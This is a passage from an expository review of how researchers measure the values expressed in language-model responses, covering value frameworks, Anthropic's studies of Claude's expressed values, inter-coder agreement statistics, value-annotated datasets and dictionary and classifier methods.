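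Hofstede's dimensions are harder to apply to a single text because he derived them from national averages. A pattern across countries need not hold among the people of one country, and there is even less reason to expect it among a model's responses. The dimensions are also broad. In the Lisbon example, individualism covers both leaving the decision to the user and setting family custom aside, which Schwartz's list separates.

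Cultural frameworks are more useful for studying which countries a model resembles. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 55 items from the World Values Survey, both as direct questions and as ordinary requests for advice, and compared the results with data from 90 countries. The study used items on which countries differ widely. This makes it easier to tell cultures apart, but it leaves out values that most countries share and that a model may express most often.

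Schwartz's list probably covers everyday advice best, since it includes prudence, ambition and pleasure as well as concern for others. It fits a model's role less well. Schwartz's original survey used "helpful" and "honest" as items for benevolence, which concerns the people one is close to. Coders who follow that assignment closely will label almost everything an assistant writes as benevolence, even a corrected spreadsheet, but those who don't will have no label for helping, the most common thing an assistant does. None of the three theories has a clear category for admitting uncertainty or keeping an answer short.

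### Building a list from real conversations

Huang and colleagues built their list from their random sample of 700,000 conversations, about nine in ten of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Claude 3.5 Haiku then sorted the conversations into four levels by how much judgement the task required. Level 1 includes questions such as what the capital of France is, while level 4 includes questions such as whether one would be happier on a rural homestead or in a city technology job. The team kept the 308,210 conversations at levels 3 and 4. Human reviewers checked 90 of Haiku's decisions and agreed with its choice to keep or drop the conversation in 97.8 per cent of cases.

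The filter kept more technical work than the word "subjective" suggests. Level 3 includes questions about how to structure an application or scale a database, because the answers depend on the user's needs. This helps explain why "technical excellence" was one of the ten most common values.

Next, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each conversation and named the values that the assistant had expressed. Sonnet was instructed to look for places where the assistant helped users pursue their own values, showed values through choices it was free to make, brought in considerations that the user hadn't mentioned, or redirected a request. It wrote two or three sentences of reasoning and then listed the values in one to four words each. It wasn't given a list of values to choose from, so it could write "filial piety" for one conversation and "architectural clarity" for another.

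To protect privacy, the team didn't read the conversations, and it removed any label that appeared in only one or a few of them. This left a list of 3,307 different values, which excludes the rarest ones.

The researchers grouped the values by turning each label into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that labels with similar meanings had similar numbers. An algorithm clustered neighbouring labels, Haiku drafted names and descriptions for the clusters, and people edited them. This reduced the 3,307 values to 266 clusters, then 26, then five. The researchers chose the number five in advance, so it doesn't show that Claude's values naturally fall into five kinds.

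| Group | Share of all value labels | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Getting things done well and efficiently |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | Accuracy, logic and learning |
| Social | 21.4% | Relationships, community and respect |
| Protective | 13.9% | Safety, security and preventing harm |
| Personal | 11.1% | Growth, autonomy and self-expression |

Five labels, "helpfulness", "professionalism", "transparency", "clarity" and "thoroughness", made up nearly 24 per cent of all the labels, while three-quarters of the values each appeared less than 0.04 per cent of the time. Reviewers had considered whether to count ordinary helpfulness, since the developers design assistants to be helpful. The team kept it because they thought a picture of Claude's expressed values would be incomplete without it.

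The rarer labels are more informative about particular situations. To find values that were unusually common in a given kind of task, the researchers compared the number of times a value appeared there (*O*) with the number they would expect if value and task were unrelated (*E*). They calculated

*r* = (*O* − *E*) / √(*E*(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)),

where *p* is the value's share of all the labels and *q* is the task's share. They treated results above 4.33 as significant, a high threshold that allows for the large number of comparisons. "Healthy boundaries" stood out in relationship advice. "Historical accuracy" stood out in discussions of controversial events, with *r* = 24.55.

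The size of *r* depends on the amount of data as well as the strength of the pattern. Suppose that, of 10,000 labels, 1 per cent are for a particular value and 5 per cent come from a particular task. We would expect 5 of the value's labels to fall in that task by chance. If there are 15, *r* is 4.6. With ten times as much data and the same proportions, there would be 150 labels instead of an expected 50, and *r* would be 14.6, although the value is still three times as common as expected. A large *r* is good evidence that a link exists, but a researcher who wants to know how strong the link is should also report the ratio of observed to expected labels.

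Many of the labels also depend on what the user said. Claude supported the user's values, strongly or mildly, in 42.7 per cent of all conversations and resisted them in 5.4 per cent. When Claude was supportive and the user had expressed a value, Claude expressed the same value 20.1 per cent of the time. When Claude strongly resisted, this fell to 1.2 per cent. A label like "authenticity" may therefore show that Claude went along with the user, while "harm prevention" in a refused request for hacking techniques is a value Claude introduced. Huang and colleagues found that Claude stated its values more openly, especially ethical values and ones about knowledge, such as intellectual honesty, when it resisted or reframed what the user wanted.

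### Accepting a label and choosing one

Six reviewers checked the extraction on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. The extracted list of Claude's values matched their judgement in 98.8 per cent of conversations (79 of 80). The figure was 93.8 per cent for users' values and 90.0 per cent for the type of response.

The reviewers could see the model's labels and reasoning while they judged. They were told to think of the values they would have named, check that the list covered these, and make sure the reasoning didn't read too much or too little into the text. That is better than only asking whether each label looks wrong. But once someone has read a plausible explanation for "practical competence", it is hard to know which values they would have named without seeing it.

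A blind test, in which people code the text before seeing any labels, is much harder to pass than an acceptance test, in which they judge labels already assigned, because many different lists can be reasonable. Suppose 12 labels would each fairly describe a conversation, and two coders each pick four at random. On average, only 4 × 4 / 12 = 1.3 of their labels will match. Yet each coder would accept every label on the other's list, so an acceptance test would score 100 per cent. That score hides their disagreement about which labels to record, and the value profile depends on those choices.

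One of Huang and colleagues' published examples shows how this could happen. A WildChat user asked an assistant to shorten the product title for some artificial desserts. The extraction returned "helpfulness, efficiency, clarity, practical competence", and few reviewers would object to that list. But a person coding the conversation without seeing the list might just as well have written "conciseness" and "following instructions", or decided that the conversation expressed no values. The researchers' prompt for explicitly stated values returned "none" for the same conversation.

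The team didn't measure how often the six reviewers agreed with each other, which they describe as a limitation. The sample was also small, and people who send feedback may have unusual conversations. The 98.8 per cent figure is decent evidence that the model rarely assigned values with no basis in the text, but it doesn't show that another labeller would produce the same profile.

Theory-based labels can have the same weakness. For Parappan and Henao, ten psychologists marked 3,000 proposed Schwartz labels, 300 for each value, as correct or wrong and accepted 95 per cent. They saw only values that had scored 4 or 5, so they could catch false labels but not missing ones. The two annotators in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* had to choose the main value themselves and agreed only 62.4 per cent of the time. The texts and tasks differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the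 gap is in the expected direction.

### From 3,307 values to four axes

A list of thousands of values is too long for comparing models, and its length is partly arbitrary. In *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, a language model merged only the most similar labels in a list of 3,302, which left 2,940. For Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, researchers merged the 3,307 values in the earlier study into 339 by hand.

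They then sampled 309,815 subjective conversations, divided equally among three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, or roughly 5,000 for each model in each language. This time the labeller marked each of the 339 values on a fixed checklist as present or absent. The checklist makes conversations easier to compare because a value is marked absent only after the labeller has checked for it, whereas a model writing its own list may leave out a value that the conversation expresses.

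The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels. The model therefore labelled its own conversations and those of two closely related models, which can introduce bias.

Requests differ across the three models and 20 languages. If people bring more personal problems to Sonnet and more technical ones to Opus, Sonnet will look warmer even if both models would answer any given message in the same way. The researchers therefore controlled for each conversation's task, its topic and the values the user expressed.

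In long conversations, controlling for the user's values may remove part of the difference that the model itself caused. A warm reply early on may encourage the user to talk about feelings, which the labeller then records as the user's values. The adjusted differences may therefore be somewhat too small, but not controlling for users' values would probably have been worse, because it would have mixed them with Claude's.

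Finally, the researchers looked for values that tended to appear together. Each conversation was now a row of 339 yes-or-no answers. They used dimensionality reduction to summarise these rows with a few axes, each of which gives every value a weight. A conversation with many values from one end of an axis scores toward that end. They named each axis after the values with the largest weights.

| Axis | Values that weigh most at the first end | Values that weigh most at the other end |
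|---|---|---|
| Deference to caution | Accommodation, adaptability, respect for preferences | Responsibility, responsible guidance, harm reduction |
| Warmth to rigour | Positive framing, encouragement | Accuracy, transparency, efficiency |
| Depth to brevity | Nuance, critical thinking, user empowerment | Brevity, compliance, respect for preferences |
| Candour to execution | Honesty, intellectual humility, transparency | Results orientation, optimisation, order |

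The four axes capture 15 per cent of the variation in Claude's values that remains after the controls, according to The Decoder. If the 339 values were unrelated and varied equally, any four axes would capture only about 1.2 per cent (4 divided by 339), so the axes pick up real patterns. But they miss the other 85 per cent, and two conversations with identical scores on all four axes can still express very different values.

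Some axes also describe opposites better than others. Conversations with more deference usually had less caution, and those with more warmth had less rigour. But depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could candour and execution. A middling score on the depth and brevity axis may therefore mean that Claude expressed both or neither.

The differences between models were small. Anthropic reports how far each model was from the average of all conversations in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual conversations vary. Sonnet 4.6 leaned 0.17 standard deviations toward warmth and 0.14 toward both deference and brevity. Opus 4.6 was closer to the average, leaning 0.08 to 0.10 toward rigour, deference and brevity. Opus 4.7 leaned 0.24 toward caution and 0.23 toward depth.

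Two models can differ from each other by more than either differs from the average. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are on opposite sides of the average on the axis from deference to caution, and they are 0.38 standard deviations apart. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. A user would hardly notice this in one exchange, but it could matter over thousands of conversations.

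Claude leaned most toward warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most toward rigour in English and Russian. Anthropic suggests that two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might come away with different ideas of how good it is. Part of the difference between languages may come from the labelling, because Hindi has polite forms that English lacks, and a model using English value names could label ordinary courtesy as warmth. The researchers reviewed labels by hand and tested 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but The Decoder notes that they couldn't rule out a remaining language bias.

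Anthropic also notes that the profiles match existing impressions of the models. For example, users had complained that Opus 4.7 hedged more than other models, and Anthropic had called Sonnet 4.6 warm in its launch post. The match is some evidence that the labels aren't noise, but it isn't an independent test, because several of these impressions come from Anthropic itself and Sonnet 4.6 may have seen similar descriptions of Claude models in its training. Having outside readers code a few hundred of the conversations blind would be an independent test, although privacy makes that difficult to arrange.

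### What each kind of list misses

Researchers can compare results more easily when they take their values from a theory, because the definitions exist before anyone sees the data. Two teams studying different models can use the same ten or nineteen values, worded the same way, and compare their results with decades of research on people. Anthropic's 339 values come from one week of traffic on one product in February 2025. A team that started from another company's chats would almost certainly end up with a different list, and nobody would know whether differences in the results came from the models or from the lists.

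Researchers can also use Schwartz's theory to predict which values conflict before they collect any text. Poole and Jahanbakhsh paired values from different higher-order groups and had a model write dilemmas around each of the 132 pairs, for a total of 1,501 scenarios. They could be fairly confident in advance that stimulation and security would favour different advice. Anthropic's researchers learned that warmth and rigour tend to exclude each other only after they had labelled 309,815 conversations, and the opposition may not hold for another company's model.

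But a coder using a value list from theory can record only the values on that list. The differences that stood out between Claude models concern whether they warn people unasked, admit mistakes or get straight to the point. A coder with Schwartz's ten values could record the warnings under security but would have to put the rest in categories that fit poorly or leave them out. Huang and colleagues report that every Schwartz value seems to have an equivalent in their list, while few of the human frameworks they examined include values such as logical coherence. Some of the equivalents are loose. For example, Huang and colleagues match stimulation, which Schwartz defines in terms of novelty and challenge, with "playfulness and humor", although a joke can be familiar.

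Lists drawn from text have the opposite problem, because almost any good quality of a response can become a value. When Claude shortens a product title, the result is brief because the user asked for that. On Anthropic's axis from depth to brevity, the values with the most weight at the brevity end include compliance and respect for preferences, which suggests that this end partly measures whether Claude followed instructions. The labels for users' values have the same weakness. The most common was "authenticity", which appeared most often in tasks involving marketing content, fiction and career materials. Many of those users may have wanted only text that didn't sound artificial.

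Anthropic's controls for task and user values reduce this problem in comparisons between models. If Opus 4.6 is briefer than Opus 4.7 on similar requests from similar users, the requests can't fully explain the difference. The controls don't show whether brevity is a value or a habit of style.

One way to decide whether a label names a value is to ask whether the model gave something up for it. If a user asks an open question about a risky investment and the model replies in two lines, leaving out a warning it could have included, it has put brevity ahead of caution, so brevity can be treated as a value. Candour can be treated the same way when a model tells a user that a business plan is weak, even though a softer reply would be more encouraging. A clear product title involves no such trade-off, so "clarity" there describes good work. This test requires judgement too, but it fits the definition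 of a value as something worth pursuing, and it would remove many of the labels that apply to almost every response.

A list drawn from text also becomes fixed once researchers start using it as a checklist. Anthropic applied value names collected from Claude 3 and 3.5 models to conversations with models released much later, so the list omits any value that only the newer models express. Repeating the open extraction on a small sample each time would show which values the list is missing, but would make the results harder to compare over time.

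Most studies of advice could sensibly compromise by starting with Schwartz's values and adding a few specific to assistants, each with a definition and a rule about what the model must give up for it. Under this codebook, the Lisbon advice would keep its four Schwartz codes and might gain one for candour, because the model tells the user plainly that the parents' custom shouldn't decide the matter. The advice would not receive a code for clarity, even though every sentence in it is clear.

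## Human coders and how far they agree

Two people who apply the same codebook will not always record the same values. Suppose they each read the same 100 essays by a model and decide whether each one expresses power. Both mark power as present in 2 essays and absent in 92, and each marks it alone in 3 more. They agree on 94 of the 100 essays, but mostly on essays where neither saw power. Of the 8 essays in which at least one of them saw power, they agree on only 2.

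### Correcting for chance

Coders who rarely use a label will agree most of the time even if they hand it out at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of texts on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. In the example, each coder marks power in 5 of 100 essays. By chance, both would mark it in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of the essays and both would leave it out in 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so *p*ₑ is 0.905. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

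The same raw agreement can go with very different kappas. In every row of this table, each coder marks power alone in 3 essays.

| Both mark power | Both leave it out | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 47 | 94% | 0.88 |
| 2 | 92 | 94% | 0.37 |
| 0 | 94 | 94% | −0.03 |

Artstein describes a real task of this kind, in which annotators look for gene names that have changed. Only about 200 of 19,000 words and symbols qualify, so two annotators who picked entirely different sets of 200 would still agree on 98 per cent of the text. Where chance agreement is low, a much lower raw figure can still be well above chance. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, two of twelve annotators labelled each text and chose the same main value 62.4 per cent of the time. Chance agreement among the ten values is only about 10 per cent, so kappa was still 0.582.

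Some researchers treat a low kappa for a rare label as an artefact. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed 92.6 per cent of the time but had a kappa of 0.067, because they judged almost everything correct. The paper also reports an adjusted kappa that removes the effect of rarity. With two labels, this adjusted kappa is 2*p*ₒ − 1, which is 0.88 for every row of the table, including the one in which the coders never found power in the same essay. Reporting how many texts both coders marked is more useful. Readers can also use that count to see when a single text could change kappa substantially. If both coders in the first example had marked one of the essays that neither marked, kappa would have risen from 0.37 to 0.47.

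Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form as

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. In the example, *D*ₒ is 0.06. The coders produced 200 labels, 10 "present" and 190 "absent", and two labels drawn at random from that pool would differ 9.5 per cent of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.06 / 0.0955, again about 0.37.

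Kappa and alpha differ when one coder uses a label more often than another. Kappa estimates chance agreement from each coder's own labels, while alpha pools them, so alpha counts the difference in frequency as disagreement. If one coder marks power in 10 essays and the other marks it in the same 10 and 20 more, kappa is 0.41 and alpha is 0.38. Alpha also works with more than two coders, missing labels and ordered scales, as *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains. On a five-point scale, for instance, a researcher can square the distance between labels, so that a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5.

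Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate* quotes Krippendorff as saying that researchers customarily require an alpha of at least 0.800, and that 0.667 is the lowest acceptable figure for tentative conclusions. These limits are conventions, but they give a common standard for judging studies of values.

### ValuesML: 66 experts and nine languages

*ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026) is probably the largest collection of text that people have coded for values. Between May 2023 and April 2024, 66 annotators with research experience on values coded its 2,648 texts, which contain 74,231 sentences. The texts were 2,354 news articles and 294 excerpts from the manifestos of 70 political parties. The team chose articles that looked likely to express values, because earlier work had found identifiable values in only about a third of ordinary texts.

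Annotators highlighted a stretch of text, usually no longer than a sentence, and assigned it one or more of Schwartz's nineteen refined values. They also recorded whether the text presented the value as attained, constrained or undecided. An article warning that a policy threatens public safety would get "societal security, constrained", even though the writer favours safety. This second label therefore differs from direction, which records whether the text is for or against the value.

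Annotators first studied a written guide, then practised on flashcards that each showed a sentence and several candidate values. The flashcards became harder over four levels. Everyone then coded the same speech by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and discussed where their codes differed. During the project, the heads of the language teams met the central team every week to settle difficult cases and add the decisions to the guide.

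Even so, alpha was only 0.546 on the ten basic values and 0.486 on the nineteen refined ones.

| Language | Annotators | Alpha, ten values | Alpha, nineteen values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 5 | 0.696 | 0.680 |
| French | 6 | 0.685 | 0.656 |
| Italian | 8 | 0.610 | 0.609 |
| Hebrew | 9 | 0.557 | 0.533 |
| Bulgarian | 5 | 0.495 | 0.473 |
| Turkish | 9 | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Dutch | 4 | 0.411 | 0.380 |
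| English | 10 | 0.409 | 0.371 |
| German | 10 | 0.367 | 0.340 |

Only the Greek and French teams passed 0.667 on the ten values. The Dutch team had one of the lowest figures even though it was the smallest, and small teams may find it easier to develop shared habits. The teams coded articles in different languages, and the articles themselves differed, so the table doesn't show which team coded best.

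Reducing the nineteen values to ten raised alpha by only 0.06, so most disagreements were not about fine distinctions such as personal versus societal security. In one American example, two annotators coded a statement that looser testing rules would provide more qualified drivers to get children to school safely. One chose concern for all people and the other chose societal security, and both readings are easy to defend.

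These figures probably overstate the annotators' agreement somewhat. The team calculated alpha from highlighted passages that overlapped by at least half their words, so a passage that only one annotator had highlighted didn't count as a disagreement. Alpha therefore measures how well annotators agreed on which value a passage expressed, after both had decided it expressed one. For comparison, alpha averaged 0.61 in the more reliable half of the 14 text-coding studies that *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) replicated, and 0.28 in the other half.

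Twenty-one curators, most of whom had also worked as annotators, then settled the disagreements. When two annotators independently highlighted the same passage and gave it the same labels, the team accepted the result automatically. Otherwise, a curator consulted the guide and earlier decisions, and could choose one of the labels, change the boundaries of the passage or discard the label. Nobody curated their own annotations. The team also translated the passages into English to find similar ones that had different labels in different languages, and the language heads reviewed those passages.

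Curation gives every sentence the final label needed to train a classifier. Some labels remain uncertain, because other curators might have decided those cases differently. Scharfbillig and colleagues acknowledge that curators may have favoured consistent interpretations over the variety in the original labels.

### Experts and crowd workers

Because hiring researchers is expensive, many projects use crowd workers, who do short tasks online for pay. Milkova and Rudnev (2026), in *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data*, compared crowd workers with experts on posts from VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. Coders decided only whether a post expressed any value. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders, was 0.44 among crowd workers and 0.53 among experts.

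Crowd workers, judged by their majority label, also tended to miss values that the experts found in posts about politics, pride in one's children and the enjoyment of life. When they marked a post as expressing a value, the experts agreed 64 per cent of the time. Experts are somewhat more consistent but far from unanimous, so the choice between three experts and fifteen crowd workers isn't obvious for a researcher who can afford either.

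The way researchers posed the question affected agreement at least as much as who the coders were. In one task, three experts read 200 posts for each of Schwartz's ten values and answered yes or no for whether each post expressed that value. Kappa averaged 0.30 across the values and was only 0.09 for conformity. In another task, three different experts read 1,000 posts and could assign each post several values from the full list. The overall kappa was 0.60, but the average across the ten separate values, 0.49, is the fairer comparison with 0.30. The two tasks also used different posts and experts, but seeing the full list lets a coder assign a doubtful post to a similar value instead of having to decide how loosely to read a single word such as "conformity".

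### A thousand readers

The largest study of ordinary readers, *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), had 1,079 people each rate 30 posts from the feeds of American X users, for a total of 32,370 annotations on 5,211 posts. Raters practised on four invented posts with obvious values, then took a short test, which they passed by getting at least two of four answers right. They scored the nineteen refined values from 0 to 6, skipping any branch of the value system they thought the post didn't express.

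To compare two people's readings of a post, the researchers ranked the nineteen values by each person's scores and correlated the rankings. The average correlation was 0.201 between two people and 0.260 between one person and the average of everyone else who rated the post.

| Compared with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
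| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on average ratings | 0.294 |
| Model fitted to the individual rater | 0.334 |

The 0.201 is not directly comparable with the 0.546 from ValuesML, so the gap doesn't show that ordinary readers agree less than half as well as experts. Most ratings were zero, and this measure understates agreement on posts where people see few or no values. If two people each see a single, different value in a post, their correlation is slightly below zero, although they agree that the other seventeen values are absent. If both see no values, the correlation is undefined and the post is excluded, although they agree completely. Epstein and colleagues recommend using the figures only to compare the methods with each other.

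On the 0–6 scale, individual raters differed from the other raters' consensus by an average of 1.1 points. They differed most on caring and humility (1.6 points each) and least on personal security (0.4). The figure for personal security is low partly because raters seldom saw that value, so nearly all their scores for it were zero.

Raters' written comments show how the disagreements arose. One post was about an American football player who publicly thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One rater thought it was about the importance of thanking the people who inspire us, which the researchers link to caring and dependability, while another thought it was about the player's success. Both readings fit the post, so coding rules could make the raters agree only by requiring one of them to ignore part of its content.

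For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement, stimulation and both kinds of security, how strongly a rater held the value also helped predict whether they would see it in a post.

The researchers used these differences to predict each person's ratings. In a pilot study, 51 people had rated the same 30 posts, and the researchers picked the 25 combinations of post and value that best captured how raters differed. Everyone in the main study rated those 25 as well. A separate statistical model for each value then combined a person's 25 answers with the predictions of a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained on average ratings. The combined predictions correlated with the person's own ratings at 0.334, 66 per cent higher than the correlation between two people's ratings.

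Most of that gain comes from training GPT-4o on average ratings, which raised the correlation to 0.294. Fitting it to the individual added 0.040, and part of that may come from the extra posts used to train the individual models. People therefore partly share a reading, and each person's reading also has a smaller personal part that is stable enough to predict.

### Error, or a difference between readers

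Content analysts have traditionally treated low agreement as a problem to fix. Hayes and Krippendorff, in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, write that researchers can trust conclusions from coded data only after demonstrating its reliability. On this view, a value with an alpha of 0.3 needs a clearer definition and better-trained coders, and if agreement stays low, the researcher shouldn't report results for that value.

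Other researchers think much of the disagreement is informative. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) separates annotation errors, which better training and guidelines can reduce, from genuine variation between readers, which it says "cannot and should not be eliminated". *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) traces this view through a decade of research on language, including the objection that combining labels into one throws away essential information in subjective tasks.

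The studies of values offer evidence for both sides. In ValuesML, the trained Greek and French teams passed an alpha of 0.667, the minimum for tentative conclusions, but neither reached the customary 0.800. Training may also weaken the influence of a coder's own values. Scharfbillig and colleagues found only weak and unsystematic links between their annotators' values and the labels they gave, whereas Epstein and colleagues found a link for eight values among ordinary readers. But 66 annotators are too few to rule out small effects. Alpha also stayed roughly level within each language team throughout the project, despite the weekly meetings. If unclear rules had caused most of the disagreement, it should have shrunk as the guide improved.

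*Taking a SEAT* (Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest agreement. Five people read 50 short comments on energy policy by residents of a Dutch municipality and chose from a list of 54 values, which the researchers then grouped into 20. Fleiss' kappa for the values was 0.014, hardly better than chance, although the same people reached 0.514 on the topics of the comments. Dobrinoiu and colleagues see this as a reason to model each reader separately, but the evidence for that is weak, because we would also expect near-random labels if people found the categories confusing.

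Giving coders some of the same texts again a few weeks later would help separate these explanations. Coders who contradict their earlier labels are making slips or guessing, while those who repeat them but differ from everyone else have a settled reading, though it may still rest on a misunderstanding of the codebook. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes a statistical test with a similar purpose, which checks whether the labels fit one shared truth or several consistent individual ones.

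Whether disagreement between readers is error or a real difference matters when each model gets a single score. Suppose half of readers see self-direction in 60 of a model's 100 answers, and the other half see it in 20. The average is 40, which matches neither group's count. A second model gets the same score if all readers see self-direction in 40 of its answers, although people experience the two models very differently. A researcher who regards the split as error would rewrite the definition of self-direction until the groups converged and then publish one number, while one who regards it as a real difference between readers would publish both 60 and 20 and say who the readers were.

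Researchers can compare models without settling the dispute. They can calculate each model's profile separately for each coder and check whether the profiles lead to the same conclusion. If every coder finds more self-direction in one model than in another, the ranking holds even if they disagree about the amounts. If the ranking changes with the coder, that is an important finding, and a single score would hide it.

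### What high agreement can hide

Coders can agree because they make the same mistake. When Milkova and Rudnev ran ChatGPT three times on the VKontakte posts, the runs agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.95. Yet only 56 per cent of the posts it marked as expressing a value also had the experts' majority label, because it often counted advertising and stock inspirational phrases. People who train together can also develop shared habits. If two coders both learn to mark security whenever they see the word "safe", both will wrongly mark a text that recommends a safe bet on a horse as supporting security.

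Stricter rules can also raise agreement by making the concept narrower. Under the ValuesML guide, annotators could assign several values to a sentence but were to favour the dominant one in doubtful cases, partly to make their labels more consistent. As a result, few sentences had more than one value. Tradition and conformity are neighbours on Schwartz's circle, so they ought to appear together fairly often. They appeared in the same sentence only 0.33 times as often as chance would predict, while self-direction and conformity, which belong to opposed groups, did so 0.64 times as often. This is probably because a coder who must pick one value usually has to choose between neighbours. A study that used these data to test whether values in text form a circle would therefore partly measure the effect of the rule.

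### Agreement on text written by models

Almost all of these figures are for text that people wrote. Model text could be easier to code because it tends to be more orderly, but the advice in it often supports several values in one paragraph, which could make coding harder. Agreement on stance can be very high, as it was between the two researchers who labelled responses for IssueBench.

In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) put 1,124 questions about human rights to four models. Each answer was labelled as aligned with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, partially aligned, misaligned or a refusal. Two annotators divided the answers between them, and each also labelled 135 of the other's. The two agreed on 81.9 per cent of these 270 answers, with a kappa of 0.801.

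This agreement is far above the figures for values in human text, but several features of the study helped raise it. The coders had only three labels to choose from, and half of the questions asked for a yes or no with a 50-word explanation, which left little room for ambiguity. The researchers used a weighted kappa, in which confusing neighbouring labels counts a quarter as much as confusing "aligned" with "misaligned". They also made sure that at least a third of the sample was misaligned, compared with a quarter of all the answers, which lowered the agreement expected by chance.

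The two annotators had also written the questions, so they probably shared a view of the right answers. One question asked whether the state could justifiably detain someone who had made credible public death threats but committed no violence. Two models answered yes, and the annotators labelled those answers "misaligned" because they read Article 9 as forbidding detention for anticipated conduct. But Article 9 forbids "arbitrary" detention, and a credible death threat is itself a crime in many countries. Other human rights lawyers could reasonably have chosen a different label, and a kappa between these two annotators can't show that.

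Some values may be so rare in a model's text that chance-corrected agreement cannot be calculated. In *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), two people checked a chatbot's responses for rudeness and found none. They agreed 100 per cent of the time, but alpha was undefined because expected disagreement was zero. The same could easily happen with power or hedonism in an assistant's advice. To find out whether coders can recognise such a value, a researcher has to add texts that clearly express it.

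Vague categories lead coders to disagree, whether a person or a model wrote the text. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), five people rated the same 30 outputs from an AI system. One criterion was whether the output kept to its intended scope, and on that criterion the most lenient rater failed 1 output and the strictest failed 13. With a single rater, the system's reported failure rate could have been anywhere from 3 to 43 per cent.

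## Dictionaries and trained value classifiers

Human coders are too slow for studies that collect millions of responses, so researchers have tried to automate the work. The simplest way is to count words. In *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*, Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues assigned each of 1,068 English words to one of Schwartz's ten values. Experts sorted the candidate words, and the team kept those that also tended to occur together in real writing.

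To score a text on a value, a program calculates the percentage of its words that belong to that value, then subtracts the percentage that belong to any value. If a 200-word text has 6 security words and 20 value words in total, its security score is 3 − 10 = −7. The score means little by itself, but the subtraction makes it easier to compare writers who use value words at different rates.

The dictionary counts the opposites "dangerous" and "safe" both towards security, because Ponizovskiy and colleagues expect people who care about security to use both words more often. This is reasonable for bloggers, who choose their own subjects. But a language model writes about whatever the user brings up, so its answer to a question about a dangerous dog will contain security words regardless of what it recommends.

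Counting words also misses implied values and ignores whom a word describes. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, give the example of a pupil who writes happily about a teacher's praise and hopes to do well in an exam. Both express achievement, but the dictionary finds no achievement words in them. It does count "friendly" and "goal", which describe the pupil's deskmate, and it counts "money" towards power although the pupil had only picked some up. *What does ChatGPT return about human values?* (2023) reports errors even in questionnaire items, where the dictionary counted "weak" towards power and "different" towards stimulation although the items were written to measure other values.

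When researchers asked people to write essays about their values, dictionary scores correlated with the writers' questionnaire answers for seven of the ten values, with correlations from 0.12 to 0.31. In Facebook posts, the scores correlated with questionnaire answers for six values, from 0.10 to 0.16. Security, conformity and power showed no significant correlation in either the essays or the posts. Adjusting the counts for words such as "not" and "very" lowered the average correlation in the essays from 0.16 to 0.14.

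### Learning from labelled text

A supervised classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. For each new text, it gives every value a probability and assigns the values whose probability passes a threshold, so a text may receive several values or none.

In 2022, Johannes Kiesel and colleagues introduced the task of detecting the values behind arguments. Their dataset drew on four cultures, as Epstein and colleagues note. The task led to ValueEval, a competition in which teams built classifiers for the same labelled data. In 2023, each item was an argument with a premise, a conclusion and a stance. In 2024, the organisers switched to single sentences from news articles and party manifestos, labelled by the ValuesML annotators for all nineteen refined values.

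*Human Values in a Single Sentence* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) reports that the best English entry in 2024 had a macro F1 of about 0.28. A classifier would get this score if, for every value, it found 28 per cent of the true cases and 28 per cent of the labels it gave were correct. About half of the sentences express no value, and the frequency of individual values ranges from 0.24 per cent of sentences for humility to 8.6 per cent for societal security. The human annotators also disagreed often, so some of the reference labels are doubtful and even an excellent classifier would score well below 1.

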